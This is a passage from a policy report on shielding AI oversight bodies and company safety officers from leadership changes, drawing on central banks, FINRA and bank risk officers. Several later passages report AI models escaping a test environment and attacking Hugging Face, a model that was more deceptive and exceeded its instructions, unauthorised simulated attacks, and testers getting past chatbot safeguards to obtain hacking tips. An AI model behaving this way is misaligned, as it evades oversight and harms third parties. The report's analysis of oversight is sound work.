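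| Writing a rule if the board doesn't respond adequately to a request | Ask for a weaker rule, reject the board's version and impose another | Public comment, written reasons and court review |
| Vetoing new independent governors | Leave their seats empty | Sitting governors can finish their terms |
| Approving the budget | Refuse to let the body spend what it collects | The statute sets a minimum levy, but not minimum spending |
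| Deciding which developers must join | Raise the threshold until few or none qualify | Written reasons and court review |
| Hearing appeals | Overturn penalties | Very little, since a company that wins has no reason to go to court |

The power to set the membership threshold may be the most dangerous of these. Thomas would start with developers of models trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations, which only a handful of models exceed. If the supervisor raised the threshold above every existing model, the governors would keep their seats but have nobody to regulate. Thomas has good reason not to let the board set the threshold, because established companies could use it to burden their competitors.

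Vetoing candidates for governor would work more slowly. Suppose the board has 12 independent and 10 industry governors with six-year terms, so two independent seats open each year. If the supervisor vetoes every candidate for those seats, each group has 10 governors after one year. After four years, the board has 4 independent governors and 10 from the industry.

The industry governors could produce the same result without the supervisor's help. Each independent candidate needs votes from a majority of the ten industry governors, so any five of them could block every candidate. Thomas wants both groups to approve candidates so that the industry respects the independent governors, but this also lets companies shrink the independent majority meant to restrain them. A simple fix would be to let governors stay until a successor arrives, as Fed governors can, so that blocking candidates would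 keep the old board in place.

Longer terms would also help. With six-year terms, eight of the 12 independent seats come open during a four-year presidency (12 × 4/6). Eight-year terms would reduce that to six, so the supervisor could not screen a majority of the independent governors in one presidential term.

### Why the supervisor can't simply have less power

Congress can't solve this problem by freeing the private body from government supervision. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, explains that courts allow private organisations to help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final authority. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

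The same rule limited Congress when it created a private regulator for horse racing. The Federal Trade Commission could approve or reject the regulator's rules but could not rewrite them. In 2022 an appeals court held that this gave the private body too much power, and Congress soon let the commission change the rules. An AI body that could block a model worth billions of dollars would probably need at least as much supervision. The more a statute protects the board's decisions from the supervisor, the more likely a court is to strike it down.

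Frazier also expects the supervisor's role to grow. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC, wanted stock exchanges to regulate themselves and the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The exchanges' performance turned out to have gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more control over their rules and disciplinary decisions. If an AI body followed the same path, power would gradually return to officials the president can dismiss.

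Thomas proposes limiting the subjects on which the supervisor can change rules and requiring it to give reasons that a court can review. This would slow political interference but probably not prevent the longer-term drift. After a serious AI accident, Congress might well give the supervisor more power, as it did in 1975. Frazier accepts that some of the 1975 expansion was justified, and there is little reason to protect the independence of a private board that does its job badly.

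His alternative is a group of smaller private bodies, each answering to an agency with expertise in its field. A cybersecurity body might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and a biological one to the health department. Decisions to punish a company or block a model would stay with the government or need its prompt review. Replacing one agency head would disrupt only part of the system. But the same president appoints all the agency heads, so this design would protect much less against a change of president.

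### Would the industry control it?

A body can be independent of politicians and still be controlled by the companies it oversees. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), compares an industry-funded AI evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to some that turned out to be very risky. The article also warns of "composition drift", in which public representatives on a board acquire conflicts of interest and gradually lose sight of public priorities.

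The comparison with rating agencies is only partly fair, because a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another, but an AI developer could not choose a different self-regulatory organisation. Thomas also argues that rivals want one another scrutinised, because each rule costs some companies more than others. That seems plausible for some rules. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while the body Thomas proposes might start with only a handful. Such a small group could fairly easily agree on rules that suit every member.

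FINRA's history gives more reason for concern. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly and that large traders had too much influence over its regulation. The SEC ordered it to put more public representatives on its board. On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The proposal would also let governors serve nine years in a row instead of six.

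FINRA argues that its circumstances have changed, since it no longer owns Nasdaq and its professional staff decide whom to punish. It would keep a public majority on its audit committee. These points are reasonable, and the SEC had not decided by late November. But the request shows that a public majority protected only by the organisation's own rules and an agency's order can be removed without an act of Congress. An AI statute could require a public majority.

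Nguyen and colleagues would go further and split up the work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards, while AI companies could fund shared testing tools. Research and public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations. This would reduce the companies' influence, but if the outside money came from Congress, politicians could threaten to cut it.

### Many auditors instead of one head

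Independent verification organisations, the licensed private auditors in the draft Great American AI Act, are another way to make oversight private. If there are many auditors, replacing the head of one affects only the developers it audits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly states have taken up the idea. California passed legislation in September 2026 that sets up a system for approving such auditors, although developers don't have to use them. Connecticut plans a pilot with up to five auditors, and Illinois will require large developers to have annual outside audits from 2028.

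This approach makes oversight depend largely on whoever grants the licences. In California that is the Government Operations Agency, whose head the governor appoints. Under the federal draft, it would mainly be CAISI. A new licensor could change oversight of every developer at once by approving lenient auditors or withdrawing the licences of strict ones. The Illinois law avoids this by naming no licensing authority. It requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developers, but developers may still choose the most lenient auditor they can find.

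Credit ratings had the same problem, and having more auditors makes it worse. Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose each developer's auditor. A separate body would decide which auditors qualify. Someone who wanted to weaken the system would then have to influence two offices instead of one, though both would still need protection.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to shield the licensing body from political shifts, and note that it need not be part of the government. ABET, a nonprofit, already accredits American engineering degrees, but a university can lose ABET's approval and keep teaching. If AI developers couldn't release a model without a licensed auditor's approval, courts would probably require the government to supervise the licensing body as it does a self-regulatory organisation.

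### Political or industrial dependence?

A private body would be most useful against a president who treats AI companies arbitrarily. When the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it published no assessment of the danger. A private body with its own testers could have published one, and its industry governors would have had reason to support publication, since their own companies might be restricted next. The supervisor could still have imposed the restrictions, but would have had more trouble justifying them.

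A president who wants lighter oversight would face much less resistance. The industry governors might welcome the change, and the independent governors could not pass a new rule without the supervisor's approval. The old rules and the staff would remain, which CAISI cannot count on, but rules for frontier AI go out of date quickly.

Thomas's design therefore makes the body somewhat less dependent on politicians but more dependent on industry. This may still be a good trade in the United States, where Congress probably can't protect the head of a government AI regulator. It would be a worse trade in a country whose law allows a public regulator with secure terms, because that regulator could be independent of ministers without giving companies seats on its board.

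## How do mandate, money and staff protect an institution, and can an AI regulator have them?

A legislature that can't protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal can still limit how much a successor can change. At central banks, a published target, the bank's own income and a large permanent staff limit this.

### A target that outsiders can check

The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2%. The Office for National Statistics, not the bank, measures inflation and publishes the figure every month. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor has to explain why in a public letter to the chancellor. Governor Andrew Bailey (2026) reported inflation of 3.4% for December 2025, which was high enough to require a letter.

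One year of above-target inflation doesn't show that a new governor tolerates higher inflation, because energy prices and harvests also affect prices. Suppose luck typically pushes a year's inflation 1 point above or below a 2% target, and a new governor secretly aims for 3%. After one year, nobody could tell whether policy or luck had caused a miss. After four years, inflation would have averaged about 1 point too high, while luck alone would typically account for only half a point (1/√4). That is fairly good evidence, but by then the governor would be halfway through an eight-year term.

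Forecasts give an earlier warning that a governor is giving up on low inflation. In February 2026 the bank expected inflation to fall close to 2% from April and stay there for the rest of its three-year forecast. A governor who accepted a forecast of 3% two years ahead would be openly abandoning the target. If the governor instead pressed the forecasters for a lower figure, their forecast would look odd beside those of private banks.

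It also matters who chooses the number. US law requires the Fed to pursue stable prices without defining them, and the FOMC chose its own 2% target in 2012. In 2020 the committee adopted a new framework that gave more weight to employment, then largely reversed it in 2025, without any change in the law. Kohn thinks the 2020 version contributed to the slow response to inflation in 2021, though many committee members disagree. Kevin Warsh set up five task forces after his first meeting as chair (Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026)), and one of them is examining the inflation framework again. In Britain the chancellor can change the target but the governor can't. When Gordon Brown switched to a different price index and a lower number in 2003, the change was public.

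### Why financial stability has no such number

Central banks also try to prevent financial crises. In an April 2026 speech, *Central Bank Independence – in Need of Further Thinking*, Bailey argued that their independence in this work is not robust enough. Financial stability has too many parts for one number to capture, and success, he said, "comes when nothing happens". Regulators protect stability with many rules. The set is essential, but any one rule may look dispensable, so a new head could probably relax several before anyone could show that the policy had changed.

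Each rule also costs particular firms money. In Bailey's experience, regulating individual firms brings the most direct and forceful challenges to a central bank's independence, and lobbying grows with time since the last crisis.

These problems are more severe in AI oversight, because it deals with a handful of very large firms and the worst outcomes have never happened. Suppose a careful regulator keeps the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and a lax successor lets it rise to 2%. The chance of getting through four years without a catastrophe falls only from 96% to 92%, so outsiders would learn almost nothing from a clean record about whether the risk had doubled.

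As a remedy, Bailey suggested defining both of a central bank's jobs in terms of the value of money. Monetary policy would protect what a pound can buy, and financial stability policy would make sure that a pound in one bank account is worth the same as a pound in another. He left open whether this definition covers everything that matters. AI regulation has no obvious equivalent, because cyberattacks and biological weapons have no common unit of harm.

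### What could an AI mandate fix in advance?

If a law can't set a target for outcomes, it can still specify what work must be done. The draft Great American AI Act partly does this. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from the model helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or acting without meaningful human oversight. Before releasing a model, large developers would have to publish which risks they assessed, what they found and what they did about it.

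The definition looks as precise as an inflation target but isn't. It says how large the harm must be, not how likely, and a new head of CAISI could decide that fewer risks count as foreseeable. Duties that outsiders can check without sharing the head's judgement would be more secure:

| Duty in the law | What outsiders could check | What a new head could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Test every model above a capability threshold | Whether a test took place | Raise the threshold, unless someone else sets it |
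| Run named tests with a minimum amount of effort | Hours spent and methods used | Assign weak testers |
| Finish by a deadline | The date | Rush the work |
| Publish the results | Whether a report appeared | Remove details as too dangerous to print |
| Report dangerous results to the legislature | Legislators would know | Dispute that a result is dangerous |

The effort requirement may matter more than it seems. Testers at AISI recently needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A head of AISI who limited the test to one hour could have truthfully reported that the safeguards held.

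Capability thresholds can be fairly concrete. For example, AISI tests whether models can complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. A law could require a warning whenever a model succeeds in, for example, half of its attempts. But the test loses its value once every new model passes it, and Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science for replacing it. They recommend certifying a developer's testing and monitoring process, because a model may change soon after passing a particular test.

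A law therefore has to let someone update the thresholds, and that person could also weaken them. A minister or legislature could set the thresholds in a public document each year, much as the British government sets the inflation target. By contrast, in its executive order of June 2026, the US government asks developers for an early look at certain models, but the threshold for choosing them is classified, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out. If a new official raised it, nobody outside the government would know.

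Fixed duties also have drawbacks. Testers who must spend their time on last year's dangers may miss new ones, and a new head may have good reasons to change course. Bailey argued in *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026) that the Bank of England's authority comes from Parliament, which sets its objectives and can amend them. The same reasoning supports allowing an AI body's mandate to be revised, as long as this is done in public.

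### Who pays for the work?

The Fed needs no annual vote from Congress to pay its bills. It earns interest on the government bonds and mortgage securities it owns, and charges banks for services such as processing payments. It covers its expenses first and passes any profit to the Treasury. In 2023 it lost about $114 billion, mainly because it paid banks more interest than its bonds earned. It kept operating as usual and recorded the loss as something to make up from future profits.

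No AI safety body has an income like this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes $10 million from Congress and a year's share of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Some reports put AISI's budget at eight times CAISI's and others at almost six times, largely because only some count the loan.

Members of Congress have proposed more funding. The Great American AI Act would authorise $300 million over three years, and a narrower House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise $20 million. Some members wanted a higher figure in the narrower bill, but House rules blocked anything above a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. An authorisation only permits the funding, and Congress still has to provide the money in a separate law, usually every year. It therefore gives CAISI little protection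 from an unfriendly Congress.

Britain plans further ahead. AISI's parent department, DSIT (2025), allocated it £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the next four years, which run past the next general election. With 2% inflation, the 2029/30 allocation would be worth about 16% less than the first year's. The department calls its figures a guide and says it may move money away from programmes that aren't delivering.

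In October 2026 the chancellor announced another £120 million for AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money would be spread over the three years to 2029/30 and raise AISI's annual budget to about £100 million. The increase shows how much AISI benefits from a friendly government, but a different chancellor could reverse it just as easily.

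The same announcement included £100 million for a new AI biosecurity lab and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. The lab won't regulate those companies, but if an oversight body accepted credits on this scale, the companies it tested could become its largest funders.

Congress could give an AI regulator more secure funding through an industry levy, like the one Mark Thomas proposes, or by letting it draw on the Fed's income. Congress chose Fed funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024 by seven votes to two.

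This funding protected the bureau from an annual budget fight, but not from its own leader. The bureau gets money only when its head asks for it, and in February 2025 a new acting head, Russell Vought, told the Fed that it needed nothing for the next quarter. That July, Congress also cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. A law for an AI body could avoid part of this problem by making the payments automatic and requiring a minimum level of testing.

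Secure funding also weakens a legitimate form of control. Congress never voted on the cost of the Fed's building renovation, and it has no annual budget vote it could use to penalise the Fed for waste. This weaker control seems easier to justify for a body with a narrow, checkable mandate than for one that decides its own priorities.

### Staff who outlast the head

The Fed's Board of Governors has just under 3,200 employees, and the regional Reserve Banks have more than 20,000. Before each interest-rate meeting, the Board's economists prepare a forecast. The minutes, which the Fed publishes three weeks after the meeting, summarise that forecast separately from the policymakers' views, and full transcripts follow after about five years. A chair can overrule the staff but can't easily hide it. Staff also publish research papers, which let outside economists criticise the models behind the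 forecasts.

The staff's forecasts are good enough to deserve some influence. The economists Christina and David Romer compared about two decades of them, starting in 1979, with FOMC policymakers' own forecasts. They found that the policymakers' forecasts of inflation and unemployment added almost no useful information to the staff's. This shows that the staff were skilled, but not how often they changed a policymaker's mind.

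Warsh's first meeting as chair, in June 2026, gives some idea of what a new chair can change quickly. The National's *Kevin Warsh seeks overhaul of Federal Reserve operations* (2026) reports that he cut the committee's statement to 130 words and removed its guidance about future policy. He also declined to submit his own economic projections. His 18 colleagues submitted theirs, and only one projected a lower interest rate by the end of the year, according to KBRA's *In His First Meeting as Federal Reserve Chairman*. The committee voted unanimously to leave rates unchanged, although the president wanted cuts.

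The chair could immediately change how the Fed communicated, but to change policy he would have had to persuade colleagues who had their own forecasts and votes. One calm meeting is weak evidence of this, since Warsh may have agreed with his colleagues. In *Can Fed's new chair Warsh pull off a Greenspan?* (2026), Oxford Economics expected his influence to grow more slowly, through the chair's power to direct staff research. His task forces also bring in outside academics and chief executives, with Fed specialists in a supporting role.

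### Do strong staffs resist legitimate change?

Critics consider the staff's continuity a fault. Stephen Moore, a former adviser to President Trump, wants Warsh to cut the staff. "They're all Keynesians," he said in the Washington Examiner's *‘Deadwood’: Warsh would shake up Fed staffing*, blaming them for 9% inflation. His figure of "3,000 economists and advisors" is roughly the Board's whole workforce, most of whom are not economists.

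The worry behind the insult is more reasonable. If every discussion starts from the same forecast, a mistake in it can mislead the whole committee. Those who reject Kohn's explanation for the slow response in 2021 mostly blame faulty inflation forecasts, which would make the staff part of the problem. Some of the Fed's best decisions also came from chairs who distrusted the usual methods. In the mid-1990s Alan Greenspan resisted raising interest rates as much as standard models implied because he believed, largely correctly, that productivity was growing faster than the statistics showed.

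However, Greenspan could do this without replacing the staff because he had the authority to disagree with them. A good arrangement probably lets a new head overrule the staff's conclusions but makes it hard to stop the staff from reaching or recording them. Recruiting people with different views would address groupthink better than having fewer people.

### Can AI bodies keep their experts?

AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff. Transformer reports that AISI has over three times as many people as CAISI, which implies a few dozen at CAISI. Both have attracted excellent researchers. In the summer of 2026 CAISI's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who previously led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team.

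The difference in resources seems to affect results. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported some privately.

Keeping such people is difficult. Apart from senior leaders, staff at the AI Security Institute earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. Paying 100 researchers £1 million each would cost £100 million, well above the £60 million a year in the institute's original plan. Some staff describe their time as a "tour of duty", and the institute also uses secondments and consulting contracts. ABC News reports that CAISI has lost staff too.

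Short stays make it easier for a new head to remake the body. If people leave at a steady rate and stay two years on average, about 14% of the staff will still be there after four years (e⁻²). If the average stay is 15 years, about 77% will. A new head of a body with two-year stays could therefore replace most of the staff within four years by controlling hiring, without dismissing anyone.

Turnover has some advantages. Knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, and people fresh from a leading company know things that a career official might not. But someone who expects to return to a company may hesitate to embarrass it. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, dealt with a related conflict by selling his early stake in Anthropic. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and may soon be worth $900 billion, so few institutions could count on every appointee doing the same. Nguyen and colleagues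 suggest scholarships in exchange for government service, stable careers and stricter conflict rules, so that people make testing their profession rather than use it as preparation for a job in industry.

### When companies can withdraw the models

A central bank doesn't need anyone's permission to see the inflation figures, and bank supervisors have a legal right to inspect a bank's books. CAISI and AISI can usually test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Nguyen and colleagues describe this access as discretionary, covered by non-disclosure agreements and granted one release at a time. AISI's researchers also don't learn how companies train their leading models.

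In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the company announced the model. But on 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, although comparable American organisations got access, according to a Financial Times story summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was reportedly the first major model that AISI had not seen before launch, and Anthropic did not explain why it hadn't given AISI access.

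Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). It reversed the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would keep its early access.

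A foreign government and two companies could have stopped much of AISI's most valuable work, even though nobody had dismissed its director, cut its budget or changed its mandate. June's export controls had already shown how this could happen. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models when the US order arrived.

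Britain could make early testing a legal condition of selling a model there. Companies could then no longer refuse without consequence, but a company that the US government forbade to share its model might skip the British market. Access is more secure in the country where the developers are based, but even there it needs a law. Nguyen and colleagues propose agreements that tie several years of company funding to several years of access, including to models used only inside the company, so that a company can't quietly withdraw the funding or the access. Such agreements would help if a company were reluctant, but not if a government ordered it to stop.

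### Which of these protections can AI bodies copy?

Of the three protections, secure funding is the easiest to copy. An AI regulator can't earn interest as the Fed does, but a legislature can give it several years of automatic funding without solving any scientific problem, and American courts have accepted a similar arrangement. Legislators, however, rarely like giving up an annual vote on funding. Secure funding also does the least to restrain a new head, who can spend the money badly or not at all.

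An AI regulator's mandate can only partly copy a central bank's, because nobody can measure AI safety the way statisticians measure inflation. A law can still require specific tests, deadlines and publication, and these requirements probably offer the most protection for their cost. They work only if someone keeps the tests up to date and someone else can complain when the regulator doesn't run them.

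Staff are the hardest of the three to copy. A law can create permanent posts and raise salaries, but it can't make leading researchers stay for 15 years when companies offer them many times as much. The Fed built its expertise over decades, when universities were training many economists and no private employer controlled the data. An AI regulator needs experts whom AI companies also want to hire, and access to models that those companies own. A legal right of access would help with both, since researchers have less reason to join or stay at a regulator that can't examine the systems it must test.

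## What protects safety teams and safety officers inside AI companies?

AI companies can offer safety staff things that government testers often lack, such as high pay and access to models still in training. But most leading American AI companies are based in California, where employers can normally dismiss people at will, and no American law requires an AI company to have a head of safety. Safety staff are protected mostly by policies that the companies write and can change themselves.

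### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI has the most detailed published rules. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each major model and recommends whether to release it. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, still refers to these rules for release decisions.

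Anthropic gives more formal power to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping this post, whose holder approves training and release decisions jointly with the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took the post in 2024. On paper he could block a release by withholding approval, but the policy set no term for the post and no limits on removing him.

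The officer's power also depends on what the policy requires. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model unless adequate safeguards were ready. It then replaced that promise with regular risk reports and a much narrower commitment to delay, which left the same officer with a weaker rule to enforce. TIME reported that the commitment to delay would apply only if Anthropic led the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

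Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body has to find the safety case adequate before the model's general release. The company's governance bodies include a council on the safety of very advanced AI, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and a broader Responsibility and Safety Council. The framework sets no terms of office for their members.

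Meta's 2025 framework left release decisions to an unnamed leadership team. xAI, now SpaceX's AI division, planned in its 2025 framework to assign "risk owners" to particular dangers but didn't give them a veto.

| Company and framework | Person or group responsible | Protection from removal | Who approves a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | One-year terms, renewable by the chief executive | Chief executive or a designee |
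| Anthropic, 2025 | Responsible Scaling Officer | None stated | Chief executive and the officer |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Safety councils | None stated | The relevant council |
| Meta, 2025 | Leadership team | None stated | The same team |
| xAI, 2025 | Risk owners | None stated | Not specified |

None of these frameworks would prevent a chief executive from replacing a safety officer who says no. Kaplan and Legg are harder to remove than the table suggests, since losing a co-founder would embarrass the company and alarm its researchers. But that protection comes from their status as co-founders, so their successors may not have it.

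### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as the total grew. The promise was for 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the total doubled every year, that amount would be 10% of it after one year and 2.5% after three. The promise also had no yearly schedule, and outsiders had no way to check it. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received its share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

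Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work across other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team as the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its small Mission Alignment team.

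The head of preparedness, who oversees the assessment of catastrophic risks, also changed often. Aleksander Mądry held the job first, from October 2023 until OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, switched to recruiting in 2025. After a gap, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. Two changes between October 2023 and July 2026 give a turnover rate of about 0.7 a year, roughly three times the level that researchers treat as a warning sign at central banks. But two changes are a very small sample, and technology companies move managers around more than central banks do.

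In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left during a reorganisation, and Saachi Jain became interim head. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the safety teams would now answer to Mia Glaese, whose job expanded to vice president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

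The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July, which OpenAI denied. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the two sides agree on much of the new arrangement. Different senior staff handle biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says that they and its lead on AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Nobody seems to have lost a job. Specialists may work better close to the researchers building the models, but dividing the work this way makes it harder to identify one person below Jain who is responsible for the overall risk.

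In these changes, people mostly resigned or moved to other jobs, and managers redistributed their teams' work. Few of the changes were open dismissals, so a rule against firing the head of safety without cause would have prevented almost none of them.

### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The following month OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead.

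On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jain said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

If this decision rested on a rule, a different chief executive with the same test results would have had to make it too. OpenAI's published rules probably didn't require that:

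- The 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Deception is not one of them.
- Deception matters indirectly. A model with a high level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one way to argue that they are adequate is to show that the model rarely deceives people. But the company may rely on other safeguards, such as monitoring.
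- The Frontier Governance Framework covers loss of control and forbids release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. However, OpenAI describes most of its risk levels in this area as "exploratory", and it decides for itself what is acceptable.

OpenAI may have stricter internal standards that it hasn't published. It also has some legal reason to follow its own framework, because California can fine large developers that violate theirs. But on the public record, the people in charge seem to have had a real choice. The rules set out tests and a process for discussing the results, but left the judgement to them.

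An outside finding supports this. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The institute and OpenAI used different tests, so their results aren't directly comparable. But either the bar had risen between the two models or it had not covered this kind of behaviour well.

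xAI's 2025 framework shows what a firmer rule about deception could look like. It required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. This limit is so lenient that it would stop few models, but outsiders can run the test, and a new head of safety could not quietly replace the number with a vaguer standard.

OpenAI has since started to turn its practice into rules. The day it shelved the model, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company said it was still working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's development into research, use by staff and public release, with a review before each move to the next. During research, models train without internet access.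 A central system can halt their output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

Some of these steps would survive a change of leader better than others. A new chief executive could remove the halt system only by ordering engineers to do it, which people would notice. The reviews are easier to weaken, because a new head of safety could accept poorer evidence.

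Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, says OpenAI made the right decision but argues that no private company should be making it. OpenAI cancelled Astra 6.1 a day before its developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. A company in a weaker position might not accept such losses. The episode also doesn't show what happens when a safety chief and a chief executive disagree, because nothing suggests that Jain and Sam Altman did.

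### The case for executive control

Companies have good reasons to let the chief executive choose the safety staff. The chief executive answers to the board for the whole company, including any harm its models do, and the board can't easily hold a chief executive responsible for decisions that a protected subordinate can veto. Strong job protection would also protect safety officers who do their jobs badly, and a company may need to replace safety leaders quickly after an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

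Safety work is also part of building a model. If testers find that a model deceives people, researchers usually have to change how they train it. A safety team with its own chain of command may learn about problems late and struggle to get computing power, as the Superalignment team reportedly did. Putting research and safety under one executive could solve this. OpenAI did so, and shelved GPT-6.1 less than three months later.

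A safety officer with a veto may also be too cautious, since people tend to blame the officer for a harmful release but not for delaying a useful product. And if only one company slows down, a less careful competitor may take its customers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows for this by letting the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

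These are good arguments for leaving the final decision with the chief executive, but much weaker ones for letting the chief executive overrule or replace a safety officer in private. Banks treat these as separate questions.

### What banks do with their chief risk officers

A bank's chief risk officer judges whether the bank is taking too much risk, often against the wishes of colleagues whose bonuses depend on taking it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, set out how to protect this person in its *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2015):

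- The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment, dismissal and any other change to the position. It should also approve the officer's pay and budget.
- The bank should generally disclose a removal publicly, and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.
- The officer should have direct access to the board and be able to meet it without executives present.
- The officer should not run any business that earns revenue or hold another senior executive job.

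The chief executive can still overrule the officer on a particular loan or trade, but needs other people's agreement to remove the officer, and the supervisor can ask the reason for the removal.

AI companies depart furthest from the last of these principles. Kaplan is also Anthropic's chief science officer, Legg is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, and Glaese runs both research and safety at OpenAI. All three are partly responsible for making models more capable. They also understand the models far better than a separate compliance officer might, so AI companies may have reason to compromise, for example by giving an executive who holds both roles a deputy who works only on safety and can go to the board.

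Some evidence suggests that the banking rules help. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in 2007 and 2008 than those where the officer reported to the chief executive. Better-run banks may have been more likely to choose that arrangement, so it may not have caused the difference.

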